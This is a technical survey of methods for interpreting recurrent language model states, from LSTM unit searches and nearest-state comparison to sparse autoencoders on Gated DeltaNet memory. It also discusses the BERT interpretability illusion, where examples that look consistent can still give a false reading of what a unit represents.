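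The phrases selected for the chord network described earlier were typical examples of three common progressions: I–V–vi–IV, which is familiar from many pop songs; I–vi–IV–V, from the 1950s; and the opening of Pachelbel's Canon. In each case a single unit tracked the progression, including variants of different lengths and versions with the same chords in another order. Comparing only stretches of equal length would have missed some of these.

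In *Predicting Process Behaviour using Deep Learning*, Evermann, Rehse and Fettke (2016) also used the tool, on LSTMs trained on business records. They treated each event as a word and each case as a sentence. In a network with just 16 units per layer, trained on a log of loan applications, they selected the event "application declined" followed by the marker for the end of a case. The matches were the same two events, sometimes with another event in between. They concluded that the active unit represents the end of a case in which the application was declined.

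Matches that repeat the selected events add little, especially in a log with few types of event, where the same pair recurs often. Matches with another event in between are more useful because they show that the unit's activity doesn't depend on the two events being adjacent. They would also fit a unit that switches on at a refusal and stays on until the case closes. Testing whether the unit is specific to refusals would also require checking how it behaves when a case ends in some other way.

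### What the line plot can handle

Strobelt and colleagues found that single units were rarely meaningful in text, which is a good reason to search with sets of units. This also makes the plot harder to use, because the user has to choose a phrase and a threshold while looking at lines for all the units. The researchers found more than 500 units hard to view at once, and the language model above has 650 in each layer. They had first tried a heatmap, with a row for each unit and colour showing its activation, but it worked even less well for large states. It also made neighbouring rows look related when their order means nothing. The researchers could not simply replace the plot with a summary, because overviews of the whole dataset had revealed little.

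In *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) similarly argue that a plot with one line per unit doesn't scale to states with hundreds or thousands of units. In *Seq2Seq-Vis*, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018) tried adding line plots to a tool for translation models, but the specialists they worked with rejected the plots as too noisy.

The matching step has no such limit, because a program can compare large sets as easily as small ones. A researcher could skip the plot, choose phrases from the text, and set the threshold by a rule, such as the value that a tenth of all activations exceed. The researcher would then lose the chance to notice an unexpected pattern in the lines. The threshold would also still be somewhat arbitrary, so it would be sensible to repeat the search with a few values and check whether the matches still suggest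 the same interpretation. Strobelt and colleagues suggested exploring other matching criteria.

### Comparing whole state vectors

An alternative is to compare complete states without a threshold, as Seq2Seq-Vis does for models that translate or summarise text. In these models, an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output one word at a time. Strobelt and colleagues stored the states that a model produced on 50,000 of its training sentences. When the user clicks on a word, the tool retrieves the 20 stored states closest to that word's state and shows the sentences they came from.

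"Closest" can mean several things. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors. The dot product multiplies the two vectors unit by unit and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so that only their directions matter. Seq2Seq-Vis searches by dot product, using Faiss, a library that makes such searches fast.

These measures can give very different results from each other and from LSTMVis. Suppose the seed phrase is a single word whose whole state is the six activations from the earlier example, (0.7, 0.1, 0.5, 0.35, −0.2, 0.2). The table compares this state with four invented ones, using a threshold of $\ell = 0.3$ to decide which units are on.

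| Stored state | Shared / extra units | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 3 / 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Every activation halved | 1 / 0 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Units 1, 3 and 4 at 0.4, the rest at −0.9 | 3 / 0 | 1.67 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| All units at 0.8 | 3 / 3 | 1.47 | 0.69 | 1.32 |

LSTMVis ranks the third state equal to an exact copy, because it ignores how far below the threshold the other units are. All three vector measures give the two different scores. LSTMVis ranks the halved state last, since only unit 1 is still above 0.3, while cosine similarity scores it as a perfect match. The dot product ranks the last state above even an exact copy, because large activations raise the score whether or not they fit the pattern. Scaling all vectors to the same length before the search avoids this and gives the same order as cosine similarity.

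Strobelt and colleagues used neighbouring states to investigate a translation error. A German sentence meant that the longest journeys begin when it gets dark ("dunkel") in the streets, but the model's English translation left out the darkness. The 20 neighbours of the encoder state at "dunkel" were mostly other uses of the word or its variants, so the encoder seemed to have encoded it correctly. The decoder states at "gets" and "streets" also seemed suitable, because their neighbours were often followed by "dark", "darker" or "darkness". These results made an encoder or decoder error less likely, and the researchers eventually traced the problem to the procedure that chooses among possible translations. It had covered too few options, and forcing it to use "dark" at the right point produced the correct sentence.

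In another sentence, the German verb for "spoke" came at the end, but in the English translation it had to come straight after "he". The neighbours of the decoder state at "he" were often followed by some form of "speak", so the state seems to contain information about the next word as well as the last one. As with the suffix unit described earlier, this pattern only shows up in the words after the match. The tool makes such patterns easy to spot by letting users move the highlight one word forward or back in all the neighbours at once.

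The third example calls for more caution. A model that converts dates into a standard format read "May 21, 2000" letter by letter. At the letter "a", the neighbours were split almost equally between "May" and "March", and the authors took this to mean that the model's state still represented both months as possible. But if an encoder reads only from left to right, its states for the two months must be identical at that point, because the letters so far are the same, and the neighbours would be split in the same way in an untrained network. The example confirms that the search works, but it reveals little about what the model has learned.

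Comparing whole states also tends to return the same word, as it did for "dunkel". Ming and colleagues found that each new word generally changes almost every unit, so much of the distance between two states can depend on the most recent word. A concept that only one unit represents can then have little effect on which states are neighbours. For example, a network with 650 units might have one that is at 0.76 inside quotations and 0 outside. If the other 649 units typically differ by 0.1 between two contexts, they contribute about 6.5 to the squared distance, while the quotation unit contributes 0.58. In LSTMVis, a user can isolate the quotation unit by raising the threshold or removing the other units from the set.

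*Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states in recurrent neural networks* (2021) points out that the same word can lead to very different states depending on the words before it. The tool it introduces measures the Euclidean distance between states within a sequence, which shows where a word has changed the state most. It also plots the states from all test sequences together and colours each by what the model would predict if the text stopped there. For one film review, the states start in the region for positive predictions and end in the region for negative ones. The plot shows how the state relates to the output, but a user still has to read the texts in a region to find out what they have in common.

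Such a plot reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, which distorts distances. Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues (2024), in *Multiway Multislice PHATE*, note that t-SNE, the method behind many of these plots, preserves local structure but distorts the overall layout, while PCA can lose local detail. It is therefore safer to find neighbours in the original vectors and use the plot only to display them, as Seq2Seq-Vis does.

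### Grouping units by the words that change them

RNNVis, the tool that Ming and colleagues developed, doesn't ask the user for a phrase. It describes each unit by the words that change it most. For every occurrence of a word $w$, the program takes the unit's activation just after the word and subtracts its activation just before. The average of these changes is the unit's expected response to the word:

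$$\hat{s}_i(w) = \frac{1}{n_w} \sum_{t:\, w_t = w} \left( h_{t,i} - h_{t-1,i} \right)$$

Here $n_w$ is the number of times the word occurs, and $w_t$ is the word at step $t$. For LSTMs, Ming and colleagues use the cell state instead of the hidden state. The program lists the words with the largest responses, positive or negative, for each unit. It also sorts units and words into groups, pairing each group of units with the group of words they respond to strongly. Users see each group of words as a word cloud.

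RNNVis gives an overview of a whole layer, which LSTMVis does not. In an LSTM with two layers of 200 units, trained on the Penn Treebank, one of ten word groups contained prepositions such as "with", "for" and "by", and another contained "would", "could", "should" and "will". Units 48 and 123 both responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs. Because RNNVis uses the size of the response regardless of sign, it can show that the two units are related. A search for units above a positive threshold would tend to find only one of them at a time.

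The overview also helped find a fault in a model. Ming and colleagues trained a GRU with 50 units to tell positive restaurant reviews from negative ones. The word cloud for negative reviews lacked obvious words such as "bad" and "worst", and when they checked the training data, they found about three positive reviews for every negative one. After they balanced the data and retrained the model, these words appeared, and test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%. The two accuracies may not be strictly comparable if balancing also changed the mix of reviews in the test set.

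The main drawback is that averaging removes context. If a text uses the same character for opening and closing quotation marks, the made-up quotation unit's cell state goes up by 1 at the first mark and down by 1 at the second. The average change is zero, so the one character that controls the unit would not appear in its list. The words inside the quotation wouldn't appear either, because the unit holds its value while the network reads them. The list for Karpathy and colleagues' line-length cell would include the line break, since the cell jumps at every one, but it wouldn't show that the cell counts down in between.

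Ming and colleagues partly make up for this with a second view, which shows the actual changes as the network reads a particular sentence. They compared "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" with a version that put the complaint first. "Though" pushed one group of units towards negative sentiment much more strongly in the original, where it follows praise and a complaint is likely to come next. An average for "though" would have hidden this difference. Word clouds also leave out the surrounding text, whereas both of Strobelt and colleagues' tools show matches in context, which makes it easier to notice that a unit depends on something several words back.

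Researchers can also group units without reference to particular words. Xie and colleagues treat two units as similar if their activations rise and fall together across a sample of inputs, and they trace these groups through the steps of a sequence and over the course of training. They argue that studies based on tools like LSTMVis and RNNVis give useful insights into specific tasks, but often don't generalise and usually examine a network only after training. Their method can show when groups of units form and how they change, but not what any group represents. To find that out, a researcher would still need to look at the inputs that activate the group.

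## Searching the memory of current recurrent language models

The searches described so far treat the state as a list of units, each with its own activation. In the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.5 and similar models, the state is a matrix, and a single token can change every number in it. Researchers can still search for inputs that produce similar activity, but they first have to decide what counts as one piece of activity.

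### How a token changes the matrix

A Gated DeltaNet layer has several heads, and each head keeps its own matrix $S_t$. At every token the head computes two vectors, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and two numbers between 0 and 1, $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$. It then updates the matrix:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any matrix it multiplies unchanged. The term $k_t v_t^\top$ is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$-th number of the key times the $j$-th number of the value. A matrix that equals a single outer product has rank 1.

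*A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (2026) describes the matrix as a store of values filed under keys. At each token, multiplying by $\alpha_t$ shrinks everything in the store. The bracket then erases a share $\beta_t$ of whatever is stored under the key $k_t$, and the last term writes the same share of the new value under that key. To retrieve a value, the head computes a query $q_t$ and then $S_t^\top q_t$. If the query matches a stored key, the result is mostly the value under that key.

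This invented example uses a two-by-two matrix, with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ throughout. The first token has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the second has (0.8, −0.6). The third token has the same key as the first but a new value.

| Token | Value written | Matrix afterwards (row 1; row 2) | Stored under first key | Stored under second key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6, 0; 0.8, 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
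| 2 | (1, 1) | 1.4, 0.8; 0.2, −0.6 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 2) | 0.8, 2.0; −0.6, 1.0 | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |

The third token replaces the first value and leaves the second intact, although all four entries of the matrix change.

The two gates do different jobs. *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (2026) explains that the older DeltaNet, which has no $\alpha$, cannot clear its memory quickly. A single $\beta$ also ties erasing to writing, because a head that stores a lot under a key must erase a lot there too. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) separates erasing from writing and reports an average benchmark score of 53.1 for purely recurrent models, up from 52.1 with the same state size. Update rules are still changing, so a search method built around one rule may need adapting for the next.

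### Why single entries are a poor unit of search

The obvious approach is to treat each entry of the matrix as a unit and list its top-K contexts. One head of Qwen3.5-0.8B has a 128-by-128 matrix, or 16,384 entries. Listing 20 contexts for each entry would produce 327,680 contexts per head, and each layer has 16 such heads.

Even if someone had time to read every list, the lists would probably be hard to interpret. In the example, the bottom-left entry falls from 0.2 to −0.6 at the third token, while the value under the second key stays the same. The entry's activation therefore depends on everything in the store, and similar activations can come from different contents. The update also has no built-in preference for particular rows. If you rotated all the keys and queries in the same way, every retrieved value would stay the same, but all the entries would change. An LSTM is less flexible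 in this respect because its gates act on each unit separately. The steps that compute the keys in a real model might still favour some rows, so entries could carry some meaning. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) constructs a network by hand in which two coordinates of a Gated DeltaNet state track whether a count is odd or even, but nothing in training pushes a network towards that arrangement.

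Research on compression also suggests that outer products are a more natural unit of the state than individual entries. *SPARE* (2026) finds that the states of such layers are close to low-rank, meaning that a few outer products account for most of the matrix, and that dropping individual coordinates is a limited way to shrink them. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, Young found that the ratio of the state's largest rank-1 component to the next largest was about 12 in layer 1, 7 in layer 9 and 3 in layer 17.

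### Learning patterns to search for

A sparse autoencoder can find patterns without anyone specifying them. Given a vector $x$ of activations, it computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is an atom, each number in $f$ is the activation of one atom, and $\sigma$ is a function such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible while keeping most of $f$ at zero. Some versions simply keep the $k$ largest activations and discard the rest.

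An atom's top contexts reveal different things depending on the autoencoder's input vector. Most autoencoders for language models use the residual stream, the vector that each layer receives, adds to and passes on at a single token. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) released such autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen models, including four from the Qwen3.5 family. Their atoms represent what the model is processing at a token. They may reflect something that a recurrent layer has just retrieved, but they don't show what else is in its memory.

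One could search the memory itself by writing out the 128-by-128 matrix as a vector of 16,384 numbers and training an ordinary autoencoder on it. Each atom would then be an arbitrary matrix, which could blend up to 128 separate writes. WriteSAE, which Young introduced in May 2026, requires each atom to be an outer product of two vectors, the same form as one of the model's own writes, so an atom needs only 256 numbers. Compared with unrestricted atoms, this raises the average reconstruction error by only 4% to 8% in layers 1 and 9, but by 75% in layer 17, where no single component dominates the state as much.

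Young ran 5,000 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long, through Qwen3.5-0.8B and collected the states from three layers. Each head got its own autoencoder with 2,048 atoms, 32 of which could be active at once. Most of the analysis concerns head 4 of layer 9.

Three of the atoms there show what a search can find. One is active at delimiters next to the numerals in a list, and on about 5% of all tokens. Another is active on the pieces of proper nouns that the text has just introduced (the model splits uncommon names into several tokens). A third tracks the continuation of factual statements. Any two of the ten leading atoms of this type are active on almost entirely different tokens, so the autoencoder has not learned the same pattern ten times.

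These lists need careful interpretation because WriteSAE learns to reconstruct the accumulated state, not the latest write. An atom can be active at a token because an earlier token wrote the pattern and it has not yet faded, so the activation may peak some way after the token that wrote it. For the proper-noun atom, it would be worth checking whether the activation starts at the name or was already rising before it.

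Young also lists heads elsewhere in the model that respond unusually strongly when an atom is active, and interprets them as reading the atom from memory. For the proper-noun atom in layer 9, the strongest of these heads is in layer 5, which runs earlier and cannot receive anything from layer 9. The measure must therefore sometimes pick up heads that only respond to the same text.

### Putting an atom in place of the model's own write

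Young tested the atoms by substituting them for writes in the running model. At a position where the autoencoder is active, the test takes the atom with the largest activation and runs the model three times:

- with the atom, scaled by its activation, in place of the head's own write $\beta_t k_t v_t^\top$;
- with the write deleted and nothing in its place;
- with a random rank-1 matrix, scaled by the same activation, in place of the write.

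Young continues each run to the model's final prediction and measures how far the next-token probabilities differ from the unmodified model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if they are identical. If the atom captures what the model was writing, using it should change the probabilities less than deletion does.

The atom beat deletion at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. The table gives the median divergence for head 4 in each of the three layers.

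| Layer | Positions | Atom | Write deleted | Random matrix | Atom beat deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The result holds across the 15 heads of layer 9 that had active atoms, with rates from 83% to 93%. It also holds in Mamba-2-370M, a small model with a different kind of recurrent layer. With atoms adapted to that model's update, the atom beat deletion at 88.1% of 2,500 positions. The random matrix usually did more harm than writing nothing, so the direction of a write matters, not just its size.

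Deletion is a fairly weak baseline, however, because it removes only the new content. The head still erases part of what it held under that key, then writes nothing in its place. In layers 1 and 17, the atom removes only about a quarter to a third of the damage that deletion causes. In layer 9 it removes more than half, but for a typical atom the model's top next-token prediction still changes about 40% of the time, compared with 63% to 70% after deletion.

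Another of Young's measurements is hard to reconcile with the table. Deleting the writes linked to a whole class of atoms throughout 20 passages raised the model's prediction error by only 0.005 bits per token. If deleting one write typically shifts the prediction by 1.09 nats, or about 1.6 bits, the error should have risen far more. The two measurements used different procedures, but the paper doesn't explain the gap, so the ranking of the three conditions seems more reliable than the size of the effects.

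A comparison with an ordinary autoencoder also limits what we can conclude about individual atoms from the test. Young trained one on the flattened state and used the strongest rank-1 component of its whole reconstruction as the replacement. In layer 9 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, this replacement beat deletion at 91.36% of positions, compared with 91.25% for WriteSAE. Success may therefore mostly mean that the replacement points in the state's dominant direction, which a researcher could find without choosing any particular atom. In a smaller run on Mamba-2, WriteSAE's specially shaped atoms did have an advantage, 82.9% to 76.3%.

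### Where the method fails

The same test came out at chance in three other models.

| Model | Recurrent layer | Positions | Atom beat deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Gated DeltaNet | 4,851 | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2-370M | Mamba-2 | 2,500 | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Gated DeltaNet | 600 | 48% |
| DeltaNet-1.3B | DeltaNet | 395 | 48.3% |
| RWKV-7-1.5B | RWKV-7 | 6,591 | 45.3% |

The 4B result is the most worrying for anyone studying large models, because the layer type is the same and only the model and the site differ. The 4B autoencoder reconstructed the state with lower error than the 0.8B one, so poor training does not explain the result. Young concludes that reconstructing a state and matching individual writes become separate goals as models grow, and proposes training on the writes directly. The proposal is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it works.

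DeltaNet failed in a different way. Its few best atoms pointed almost exactly along the model's own writes, with a median cosine similarity of 0.997, compared with 0.26 at the main Qwen site. But replacing writes with atoms worked no better than deleting the writes. Young's explanation is that nothing fades without $\alpha$, so the state reflects the whole history and the atoms match the average write rather than the one being replaced.

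Even at the main site, only 316 of the dictionary's 2,048 atoms were active on held-out text. A different rule for choosing active atoms left only 16 unused, but about 1,142 were then active at each token, so a list of contexts for any one atom would be less informative.

Young divides the 316 atoms into two types by how closely they align with the model's writes at the positions where they are active: 222 "registers", which align to some degree, and 94 "bundles", which hardly do. When Young repeated the training with different random seeds, the number of atoms of each type varied by only 4% to 12%, but fewer than 1% of individual atoms had a counterpart in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

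This criterion is strict. The similarity of two outer products is the product of the similarities of their parts, so both vectors must match at about 0.95 for the atom to count. Some atoms could serve the same function in two runs and still miss the threshold. Even so, the result means that a label such as "marks delimiters next to list numerals" describes an atom in one trained dictionary and is not yet a claim about the model. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the known failure modes of sparse autoencoders, so it is not specific to matrix states.

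The replacement test can't validate such a label, because its result doesn't depend on how the atom is labeled. Registers and bundles passed at nearly the same rate, 91% and 89%, and a bundle with no convincing interpretation would pass as easily as the delimiter atom. A better check would be to train a second autoencoder from a new seed and look for an atom that is active at the same tokens, whatever its direction. If one exists, the pattern in the contexts is probably a property of the model; otherwise, the label may describe an arbitrary way of dividing up the state.

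### Comparing features with those of transformers

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) matched atoms by their activity in this way, but in the residual stream. They compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text with the same tokens. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 atoms for every layer of both models and recorded the activations over a million tokens. They then matched each Pythia atom to the Mamba atom whose activation correlated most closely with its own.

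The average best correlation between the recurrent model and Pythia, a transformer, was 0.74. The same comparison gave 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different seeds, and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders for the same Pythia model. Switching from a transformer to a recurrent model therefore lowered the match only slightly more than retraining the transformer did. Individual neurons in the recurrent model and the transformer hardly matched. Repeating the comparison with RWKV-169M gave similar but slightly lower results.

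The 0.81 also suggests that atoms can be fairly stable across seeds when researchers compare what activates them. It can't be compared directly with Young's figure of under 1%, because the vectors, dictionaries and measures all differ. Applying the activity-based measure to WriteSAE would show how much of the instability comes from the strict cosine threshold.

Much of the similarity between Mamba and Pythia comes from simple features. The closest pairs were mostly atoms that respond to a single token, such as a digit or a suffix, and any two models with the same vocabulary might well develop those. Atoms for broader themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The two atoms in these pairs often shared a theme, but the examples that activated them most strongly differed. Pairs with correlations below about 0.2 rarely made sense to a reader. The study supports the idea that recurrent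 models and transformers represent much the same things at a given token, but it provides little evidence about whether they remember them in the same way.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) emphasizes the differences more. It compares Mamba-130M with the smaller Pythia-70M over 10 million tokens and finds that Mamba groups features in a way specific to its architecture. However, the Mamba dictionary has 12,288 atoms and the Pythia one has 32,768. A smaller dictionary may have to merge concepts that a larger one can separate, which would also change the grouping. The paper acknowledges this problem and argues that the structure in Mamba is too distinctive for dictionary size to explain it. The comparison by Wang and colleagues is more convincing because it used dictionaries of equal size and measured how much difference retraining alone would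 make.

Young cites Wang and colleagues and three other papers as extending this line of work to Mamba and RWKV, but none of the three trains a large sparse dictionary. Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, use an autoencoder to compress 768 numbers into 230, to summarize the activations rather than to list concepts. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, show that several other tools for transformers, including probes, also work on Mamba and RWKV. They also note that RWKV's state changed from a vector in version 4 to a matrix in version 5, so the unit-by-unit methods in earlier sections suit only the older version.

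In the third paper, *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) examined the memory directly by training a decoder to reconstruct passages from Mamba's state after reading them. With the 130M model, a score for overlap with the original fell from 98.6 for passages of 4 tokens to 66.6 for 256 tokens. In news text, reconstructions from the 130M model left out about half of the numbers, and those from a 1.4B model left out 23%. The decoder may have missed information that was in the state. Still, these results suggest that if a search for a phrase containing a date returns matches regardless of the date, the state may no longer contain the date.

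Wang and colleagues also found that Mamba can store a token one step late, which affects how to display matches. They gave Mamba sequences in which token A came before token B and later appeared again, so that B was the natural prediction. They then altered the input to the state at one position at a time in layer 17, the most important layer for this task. Altering it at B had almost no effect, but altering it one token later lowered the score for B by between 9 and 17 points. The delay occurs because a short filter mixes each token with the few preceding ones before the result enters the state.

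Gated DeltaNet layers also take in a short window of recent inputs, so the same delay could occur there, although nobody seems to have tested it. A list of contexts would then tend to end one token after what the atom represents. Young's delimiter atom might be an example. The head could be storing the numeral at the full stop after "3" in a numbered list, in which case the atom would represent numbering more than punctuation. One sign would be an activation that changes with the numeral while the delimiter stays the same.

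## Why consistent examples can give a false reading

Every search described so far ends with someone looking at a list of examples and deciding what they share. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that a unit may not represent what its examples share, even when nearly all of them fit an obvious pattern. BERT is a transformer and carries no state from word to word, so applying this result to recurrent networks is an inference. The inference is reasonable because most of the paper's explanation concerns the text, the arrangement of similar sentences and the people who read the lists.

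### One neuron in three kinds of text

BERT's last layer produces a vector of 768 numbers for a special marker at the start of each sentence, and researchers often use this vector as a summary of the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues call each position in the vector a neuron, and it corresponds to a unit in a recurrent network's hidden state.

Among questions from Quora, a question-and-answer website, those that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, including "Angel" by Eric Clapton and "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. Anyone who saw only these questions would probably decide that the neuron detects song titles, or perhaps questions about what something means.

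In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In novels, the top sentences described a character taking something out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. The model was the same each time. Each list suggests a simple reading, but no single reading fits all three. The authors call this an interpretability illusion and saw it in many other neurons.

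### Random directions produce equally convincing lists

To find out how common the illusion is, Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other samples from Wikipedia and 198,085 sentences from novels. They picked neurons at random and, for each one, listed the ten sentences in a corpus that activated it most.

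The researchers made similar lists for random directions. A direction is a vector $v$ of 768 numbers, and a sentence vector's activation along it is the dot product of $v$ and the sentence vector. A single neuron is the direction with a 1 in that neuron's position and 0 everywhere else, while a random direction combines all 768 neurons in random amounts. For further comparison, they made lists of ten sentences chosen at random.

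Two annotators read each list and noted any property that several sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or their length. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the list was random.

| Type of list | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average sentences per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 20 of 25 | 3 | 2 | 6.80 |
| Random directions | 27 of 33 | 0 | 6 | 6.89 |
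| Random sentences | 4 of 29 | 14 | 11 | 5.05 |

The annotators agreed on a pattern in 82% of the lists for random directions, about as often as for neurons (80%) and far more often than for random sentences (14%). The result for random directions removes most of the support that the comparison with random sentences would otherwise give the method. A network would not be expected to dedicate an arbitrary mixture of all its neurons to song titles. Even if the network stored a concept along one direction, a random direction would hardly line up with it, because their cosine similarity would typically be about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.04. A clear pattern in a neuron's list is therefore little or no evidence that the neuron has a special connection with what the sentences share.

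The samples are small, so the study could have missed an advantage for neurons of up to about 20 percentage points. The rates also varied between corpora. In the novels, both annotators found a pattern for only three of six neurons and two of six random directions.

The researchers then counted each neuron's different patterns across the four corpora, treating patterns with the same meaning as one, and found an average of 2.5. Some of this variety may be real. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of how networks store many features in few dimensions, describes two reasons one neuron might respond to several unrelated features. The features may share neurons because there are more features than neurons, or the sharing may be an accident of the network's random starting weights that training never undid. In either case, each list would be correct but incomplete, and someone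 with a single corpus couldn't tell that anything was missing.

### Why almost any direction has a tidy list

Sentences about similar things tend to have similar vectors, so they form clusters. Whichever direction you choose, some cluster lies furthest along it, and most of the top-ranked sentences will come from that cluster.

In this invented example, each sentence vector has two numbers. One corpus contains questions about songs, clustered around (3, 1), and questions about maths, clustered around (1, 3). The other contains sentences about battles, clustered around (2, −1), and sentences about rivers, clustered around (−1, 2). The table gives the typical activation of each cluster along three directions.

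| Direction | Songs | Maths | Battles | Rivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1: (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Unit 2: (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Random: (0.8, 0.6) | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

If the clusters are tight, all three directions give a consistent list in both corpora. The random direction appears to represent songs in the first corpus and battles in the second. The two topics have nothing in common except that each is the furthest cluster along that direction in its corpus.

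The reading can change between corpora only if they occupy different parts of the space, and the four real corpora do. A linear classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy, using only the sentence's vector. Bolukbasi and colleagues also compared the top ten activations for the same neuron in different corpora. The ranges overlapped in only 38% of comparisons. In the other 62%, one corpus's entire top ten scored higher than the other's, so a top-ten list from the two corpora combined would contain sentences from only one. Pooling corpora can therefore hide the illusion, so it is safer to make a separate list for each.

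The researchers tested the role of clusters by checking whether the sentences in a top-ten list were about as similar to one another as they were to their nearest neighbours in the full space. The overlap between the two sets of similarities, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for directions in which annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the rest, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

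They conclude that the patterns come primarily from local clusters, but that seems to be a stronger claim than this result supports. Both scores are close to zero, perhaps partly because each comparison involves few sentences, and the difference was not statistically significant in either Wikipedia corpus on its own. The result supports clustering as one cause of the illusion but doesn't show how much of the illusion clustering explains.

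A few unusual sentences also appeared in many of the lists. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences with the greatest average distance from all the others made up 48% of the entries in the neurons' top-ten lists. A question about a word in Dr. Dre's song "Still D.R.E." was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and a question about songs by Noel Gallagher was in the top ten for 40. Both contain quotation marks inside quotation marks, like the examples for neuron 221. "Song titles" may therefore describe the oddest sentences in the corpus better than it describes the neuron. But outliers can't fully explain the illusion, because it persisted after the researchers removed the most distant 1% and then 10% of sentences.

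### Concepts with and without a direction

To explain how a list can be consistent without revealing what a direction means, Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a network can represent a concept:

- A **local concept** is a cluster. Sentences that share the concept are close together, but there is no direction along which they become steadily more common.
- A **dataset-level concept** has such a direction, but only in the part of the space where the sentences of one corpus lie.
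- A **global concept** has a direction along which it becomes more common wherever you start.

Neuron 221's activation could justify the general claim "this neuron represents song titles" only if song titles were a global concept and the neuron lay along that concept's direction. All three kinds of concept can produce the same top-ten list, so the list alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

The researchers therefore looked at the whole range of activations, using words as a stand-in for concepts. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus by activation, divided it into five equal groups and counted a word's occurrences in each. They looked for words whose frequency rose at every step from the lowest group to the highest, or fell at every step. Five groups in random order would show such a trend 2 times in 120, or 1.7% of the time. They tested all 768 neurons and the 915 words and symbols that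 occurred at least 100 times in every corpus.

| Corpora in which a steady trend had to appear | Share of neuron–word pairs |
|---|---|
| One | 22.7–29.6%, depending on the corpus |
| Two | 7.4–10.9% |
| Three | 3.0–4.2% |
| All four | 1.9% |

The last figure, 1.9%, is far higher than chance would produce. If the order of the groups were random and independent in each corpus, a pair would pass in all four about once in 13 million times. There are about 700,000 pairs, so probably none would pass by chance, but more than 13,000 did. In most of these, the word either rose in all four corpora (0.8% of pairs) or fell in all four (0.8%). So some directions in BERT have a meaning that holds across different kinds of text.

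The table also shows that only 6% to 8% of the trends in any single corpus appeared in the other three, so most did not generalise beyond it.

The general trends mostly involved common words and punctuation. The quotation mark showed a steady trend along 125 neurons, the most of any item, followed by "can" with 120 and "is" with 99. "God", with 76, was one of the few topical words near the top. The result for the quotation mark suggests that BERT spreads information about quotation over many neurons, unlike the LSTM in which Karpathy and colleagues found a single cell for it.

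A reader can easily miss the global concept a neuron represents by looking at a top-ten list. Most sentences involve several concepts, so the ten sentences may share another concept as well. A direction can also combine several global concepts. If it combined ten, the list might contain one sentence for each and seem to have no pattern.

Some neurons may be less prone to the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote one particular next word, and argues that they should behave consistently because their effect on the prediction is the same in any context. Each neuron's top examples came from at least two of the collections in the Pile, a large and varied dataset. That is fairly weak evidence of consistency, and the paper acknowledges that the examples could still mislead if a neuron reached its maximum in only one type of text. The argument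 might also apply to recurrent units that predict what comes next, such as the unit that peaks before the suffix *-ion*.

### How well people read examples

Annotators can also see patterns that mean nothing. Two annotators judged each of the 29 lists of random sentences. Both found a pattern in 4 lists and only one did in another 11, so 19 of the 58 judgements, about a third, were positive. The sentences in some of these lists probably did share a topic by chance. The annotators also differed greatly in how readily they reported patterns. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 lists, while another recorded 40 in 25 lists.

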